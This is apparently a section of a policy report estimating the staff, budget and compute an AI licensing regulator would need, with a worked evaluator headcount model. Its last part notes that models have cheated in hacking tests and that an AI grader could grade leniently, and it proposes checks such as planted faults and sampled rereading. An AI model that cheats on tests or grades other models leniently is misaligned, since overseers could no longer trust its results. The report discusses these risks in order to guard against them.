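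Routine reading alone would be a steady load for the regulator. If there were ten large developers, each would send a quarterly summary of the risks from its internal use of models and a yearly compliance audit, for a total of 50 documents a year. If six of the ten counted as very large, two assessments and two formal responses for each of those would add 24. The regulator would therefore have about one document to read every five days, in addition to any incident reports.

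A decision to make a company change or withdraw a product has to come from a public official whom the courts can hold to account, though a private auditor can advise the company. The July bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model immediately on a preliminary judgement, without a technical assessment. The suspension would last at most 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within the first 10 days, and the secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of that request and show adequate evidence for the order. The secretary could not issue a second preliminary order on the same facts.

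Officials would therefore have about six weeks to turn a warning into a case that could survive in court. A longer order would need a written finding, and also a technical assessment if the department had published methods for one. It would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. These limits would have suited the dispute over Fable, in which the government shut down a model without publishing its evidence. The bill would also stop officials from using other laws to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the department had no testers of its own, it would depend on the auditor's evidence to defend the order, even if the auditor had approved the model a month earlier.

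## How many people and how much money and compute an AI licensing body would need

Published estimates for a public body that oversees frontier AI range from $26 million to $155 million a year in budget, and from about 100 to several hundred in staff. None of them covers everything a licensing body would do. The American estimates are mostly for testing models, and the European ones are for enforcing the AI Act, which doesn't require licences.

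### Published estimates

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, made the most detailed estimate. It listed the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives to CAISI, the American testing centre, and estimated how many people each would need. It put the cost per person at about $350,000 a year, which covers running costs and a salary of $195,200, about the maximum at the British institute.

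The largest item is $24.6 million for developing tests and standards. Monitoring the field and running the tests would cost $13.7 million, sharing results and working with industry and other countries $10.2 million, and bringing researchers into government $3.5 million. Managers, support staff, contractors and compute raise the total to $84 million, which implies a staff of roughly 180 to 200. A smaller centre that only ran basic tests and wrote baseline standards would cost $26 million. The president requested a similar amount for 2027, $27 million, but officials prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos.

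IFP's assumption that a test, once built, can run for many years without a major update looks optimistic. Mythos has already completed the British institute's simulated network attack in some attempts, and once models complete a test every time, it no longer shows which of them is more dangerous.

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a larger version of the same centre, with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $67–155 million a year to run, plus $155–275 million to set up. Besides testing models, the staff would advise the president in emergencies and research how to make AI more reliable.

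Much of the set-up cost is probably for security. The memo calls for a computing facility that meets RAND's level 5, the standard for stopping state hackers' top-priority operations, with no connection to outside networks. The facility would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips. At $31,000 each, the price implied by the Super Micro smuggling case, these would cost $4 million to $16 million, a small part of the total. According to the memo, the centre would need such a facility to hold a company's model weights without an unacceptable risk of theft.

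The draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which would also have licensed private auditors. Congress would still have had to provide the money separately. Transformer reports that legislators tried to get closer to $100 million through another bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, but a House rule capped the centre's funding in that bill at $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected $20 million to let the centre do its present work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

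The European estimates are of staff numbers rather than money. *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) asked for more than 200 staff in the AI Office's safety and compliance units by the end of 2025. Voss based this figure on the 200 people the Commission had promised for the Digital Services Act and the more than 150 already at the British institute, which had no law to enforce.

The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 for the whole AI Act. Their July 2025 statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, says they wrote the chapter for only 5 to 15 companies. They also wanted a separate unit to follow new developments, because the AI Office's staff were too busy with urgent deadlines. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising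 general-purpose models alone. Christoph reports this number but does not explain how Pour Demain arrived at it.

The Commission's own plans have been smaller. The EU's AI Office wanted 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a scheme in which companies can test AI products under supervision, according to *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

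In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing systems, mostly in other high-risk industries. They concluded that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. They recommend that public staff run the tests that need access to a model's internal workings, and that private firms under public supervision run the tests that don't need this access and most security audits. This division would reduce the number of public employees needed.

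| Estimate | Size | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, reduced centre | $26 million a year | Basic tests and standards | Cost of each task |
| IFP, full centre | $84 million a year | Testing, standards, monitoring and international work | Cost of each task |
| FAS | 80–150 technical staff; $67–155 million a year plus set-up | Testing, research and emergency advice | Estimates of staff and facilities |
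| Great American AI Act, draft | $100 million a year | Testing centre that also licenses auditors | Legislators' proposal |
| Voss | More than 200 people | The AI Office's safety and compliance units | Comparison with two other bodies |
| Leaders of the EU code's safety chapter | 100 people for safety, 200 for the whole Act | Enforcement of the AI Act | Expert judgement |
| Pour Demain | At least 160 people | Supervision of general-purpose models | Review of the Office's planned resources |

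Most of these figures aren't based on the number of models to be tested or the time allowed for each test, though these largely determine how many evaluators a licensing body needs.

### A worked example: how many evaluators

As an illustration, suppose eight companies need licences and each releases four models a year. Eight is within the range of 5 to 15 that the code's drafters assumed. Four releases a year may be too low, because some companies released models only two months apart in 2026, a rate of six a year.

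Suppose also that each evaluation takes 60 person-weeks, which is the least certain number here. The British institute tested more than 30 models in its first two years, with an average of about 60 technical staff. At 42 working weeks a year, that is about 5,040 person-weeks, or a rough ceiling of 168 per model. The staff spent much of that time on research, so 60 is plausible.

The year's work is then 8 × 4 × 60 = 1,920 person-weeks, enough for 46 evaluators. At IFP's rate, staff for each evaluation would cost about $500,000.

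But 46 evaluators would be enough only if some models could wait to be tested. If the licensing body must finish each test within three weeks, each model needs 20 people, and three models released together need 60. To have 60 people at work in an average week, the body must employ about 74, because some will be on leave, ill or in training. The deadline therefore raises the headcount by more than half, although the amount of testing is the same.

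A regulator could easily have three models to test at once. With 32 releases a year and three weeks of testing for each, it would be testing an average of 1.8 models at any time. If releases came at random, the number under test would follow a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting independent events.

| Models the body can test at once | Evaluators at work | Evaluators employed | Weeks a year with more models than that |
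|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 15 |
| 3 | 60 | 74 | 6 |
| 4 | 80 | 99 | 2 |
| 5 | 100 | 124 | Less than 1 |

Real launches probably bunch together more than random ones, because companies respond to their competitors' releases. The body would then be overloaded more often than the table shows.

A longer deadline doesn't reduce staffing much if launches come at random. With six weeks for each test, one model would need only 10 people at a time, so 30 people could do the work if three companies launched in the same week and no others followed for a while. But if launches came at random, twice as many tests would overlap, and the body would still need nearly 60 people at work. A one-week deadline would be too short for a study with human volunteers, however many people worked on it.

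The 74 evaluators would spend about 62% of their working time on evaluations. The time left between launches, equivalent to 28 people working full time, could go to writing new tests and rechecking released models. That might not be enough, because IFP budgets $1.80 for developing tests and standards for every dollar it budgets for monitoring and running tests. At that ratio, the body would need about 55 more people.

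### The rest of the staff, and the bill

A licensing body would also need people to inspect security, investigate incidents and defend its decisions. The numbers below are assumptions, except for two ratios: the nuclear regulator's two resident inspectors per plant, and IFP's one manager or support worker for every six to ten technical staff.

| Staff | Number | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
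| Evaluators | 74 | Three tests at once, three weeks each |
| Resident security inspectors | 16 | Two at each of eight companies |
| Visiting attack team | 8 | Tries to steal weights and defeat chip security |
| Incident investigators | 10 | Two teams of five, for two incidents at once |
| Lawyers and licensing officers | 16 | Two for each company |
| Computer engineers | 10 | Run the test systems and keep them secure |
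| Managers and support staff | 22 | One for every six of the others |
| Total | 156 | |

The total is close to Pour Demain's 160, but that is a coincidence.

Employing 156 people at $350,000 each would cost $54.6 million a year. IFP adds 10% for other overheads, then 10% of the new total for contractors and 8% for compute, for a final total of about $71 million. The same people would cost €37 million at the European Commission's average for an official, but the Commission has struggled to hire AI specialists on its pay scales. Every $50,000 per person that technical staff cost above IFP's estimate would add about $9 million.

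At IFP's 8%, this body would have $4.8 million a year for compute. That would nearly cover the long hacking tests described earlier, in which 780 attempts per model cost about $156,000 at average prices, or $5 million for 32 models. At Bowley's rough figure of $1,000 an attempt for Mythos, testing 32 models would cost $25 million. These tests also cover only hacking. The law could make developers supply the compute, as the EU's rules allow, but the regulator would still want enough of its own to repeat some tests without the developer's help.

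Secure facilities would add $15.5–27.5 million a year if FAS's set-up cost were spread over ten years. That raises the total to $86–98 million a year, or $11–12 million each if eight companies shared it equally. Each company's share is slightly more than 1% of the $1 billion in yearly AI spending at which Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would start to apply, so the industry could afford it.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and excludes secure facilities. In every row, the body can handle all the tests except during about six to eight weeks a year.

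| Assumption changed | Total staff | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 156 | $71 million |
| 30 person-weeks for each evaluation | 113 | $51 million |
| 168 person-weeks for each evaluation | 313 | $142 million |
| 5 companies | 114 | $52 million |
| 15 companies | 247 | $112 million |
| Six models a year from each company | 186 | $84 million |
| 55 more people to develop tests | 221 | $100 million |

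The total depends most on how long each evaluation takes, which is also the estimate with the least evidence behind it. Testing institutes could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing how many hours they spend on each model. The number of companies that need a licence has the second-largest effect, and legislators can control it through the licence threshold.

Hiring would take longer than finding the money. Recruiting the evaluators alone would take more than two years at the British institute's pace. That institute had its own head-hunters, who travelled to California to meet candidates, according to those who drafted the EU code's safety chapter. FAS expects its centre to need more than 18 months to reach full capacity.

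### Surge capacity and borrowed staff

Employing enough people for every busy week is expensive. To run four tests at once instead of three, the body would need 25 more evaluators and about four more support staff, which would cost roughly $13 million a year. In the random model, the extra capacity helps in about four weeks a year. Borrowing 20 people for those weeks would be much cheaper, provided they already knew the tests.

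American agencies can lend each other staff, and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets them borrow people from universities and some non-profits. IFP also suggests that other agencies could buy tests from CAISI and a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses could pay for surges. But it calls loans of staff and sales of tests piecemeal solutions that would not support even its $26 million centre. Borrowed experts can leave when their own employer gets busy, which is likely in an emergency that affects several agencies.

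Secondments would work best if the licensing body kept a trained reserve of outside specialists. It could give 40 of them security clearance, have them take part in one evaluation a year, and pay a retainer for the right to call them in. It should not borrow evaluators from the companies it licenses, even though those companies employ many of the best candidates.

A regulator can also hire contractors. The EU's AI Office planned a €9.08 million tender for outside help with assessing the risks of general-purpose models, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. That is about what 38 Commission officials cost for a year. Contractors can start sooner than officials, but someone inside the Office has to judge whether their tests are any good.

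A surge of tests also requires computers. FAS proposes running the less sensitive tests at the Energy Department's laboratories and exploring whether a planned national computing reserve could help in an AI crisis. Borrowed computers would suit tests of models whose weights are already public, but would be less suitable for an unreleased model unless the laboratory met the same security conditions as the developer.

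### Pooling experts and sharing tests

*The AI Act's enforcement gap* (Króliński, 2026) describes a draft Polish law that would make a new commission the only authority checking AI products on the national market. France plans to involve 14 bodies. The Polish government argued that it would be wasteful for every regulator to build its own AI team, and that the regulators would compete for the same few specialists.

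Another reason, from the worked example, is that a pooled team copes better with uneven work. Suppose two bodies each license four of the eight companies and each keep 40 evaluators at work, enough for two tests at once. Each would be overloaded for about three and a half weeks a year, often while the other had people to spare. One body with all 80 evaluators could run four tests at once and would be overloaded for about two weeks a year.

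Króliński warns that a single body must learn about every sector in which companies use AI, from health care to policing. This is a serious problem for Poland, which has to check finished products. It matters less for frontier models, because a hacking test is much the same whichever company built the model.

Pooling also leaves all the testing dependent on one budget. After Poland's finance ministry objected to the cost of a separate office, the February 2026 draft put the commission's support staff inside the Ministry of Digital Affairs. That ministry would control the staff and money of a body meant to oversee its policy area independently. A licensing body for frontier AI would need its own budget, or at least one that the officials promoting AI could not cut.

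Countries can also share testing. The British and American testing centres have agreed to share research and model testing, according to Transformer. Christoph describes an international network, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, that is developing shared methods of evaluation and documentation. In the worked example, if another country did half of each evaluation, the licensing body would need 43 fewer people and save about $20 million a year.

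The saving would be smaller in practice. A regulator that refuses a licence has to defend the evidence in its own courts, so its staff must understand a foreign test well enough to explain it. The American government's test of hacking ability is classified, which limits what the government can share. Some duplication is also worth paying for, because one centre can miss faults that another finds, as the British and American records suggest. If countries shared methods and records, each could repeat the most important tests and accept the other results.

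### AI systems as evaluators

AI systems already do some of this work. The British institute uses them to mark other models' answers. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which one model plays the user and tries to get the model under test to behave badly, and another scores the conversations. Anthropic tried it on 14 models with 111 starting scenarios. In 2026 an official at the US nuclear regulator credited AI tools with shortening reactor reviews, which involve long technical documents like the ones a security inspector would have to read.

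People could not read all the output from a large test. Ten attempts at each of 78 hacking tasks, with 50 million tokens an attempt, come to 39 billion tokens. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than a thousand working years to read them. Much of this is the same text, processed again at every step, but even if 99% were repetition, the rest would take more than 11 working years to read, about eight times the 60 person-weeks allowed for the entire evaluation. IFP notes that somebody has to study a model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. AI systems can search all the records for such cases and pass the doubtful ones to people.

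If AI did half of the work in each evaluation, the body in the worked example could manage with 113 people instead of 156. It would still need people to design tests, run studies with volunteers, inspect buildings and testify in court. It might also use the time saved to test more thoroughly, in which case the headcount would not fall.

The most capable evaluator may be a licensee's own model. If the licensing body used a company's model to evaluate that company's next one, the two might share blind spots, since developers often train successive models in similar ways. A developer could also make its model grade leniently, on purpose or by accident, which outsiders would find hard to detect. Models have cheated in the British institute's hacking tests, so instructing a model to grade honestly may not be enough to ensure that it does.

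Using a competitor's model avoids some of this, but it could expose an unreleased product to a rival company and let the rival's model influence the result. Customers can also lose access to any commercial model within a day, as happened with Fable and Mythos in June. A regulator that relied on a licensee's model for its tests could lose its tools by suspending that licensee.

The licensing body could reduce these risks by using models from at least two companies, plus an open-weight model that it runs on its own machines. It could plant known faults in test records to measure how many each AI evaluator catches. Staff could also reread a random sample of the records that the AI had cleared. If they reread 300 and found no missed faults, the body could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the cleared records contained one. Rereading would not catch faults too subtle for the staff to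 recognise, so the body would still need some of the best human testers to check the AI's work.
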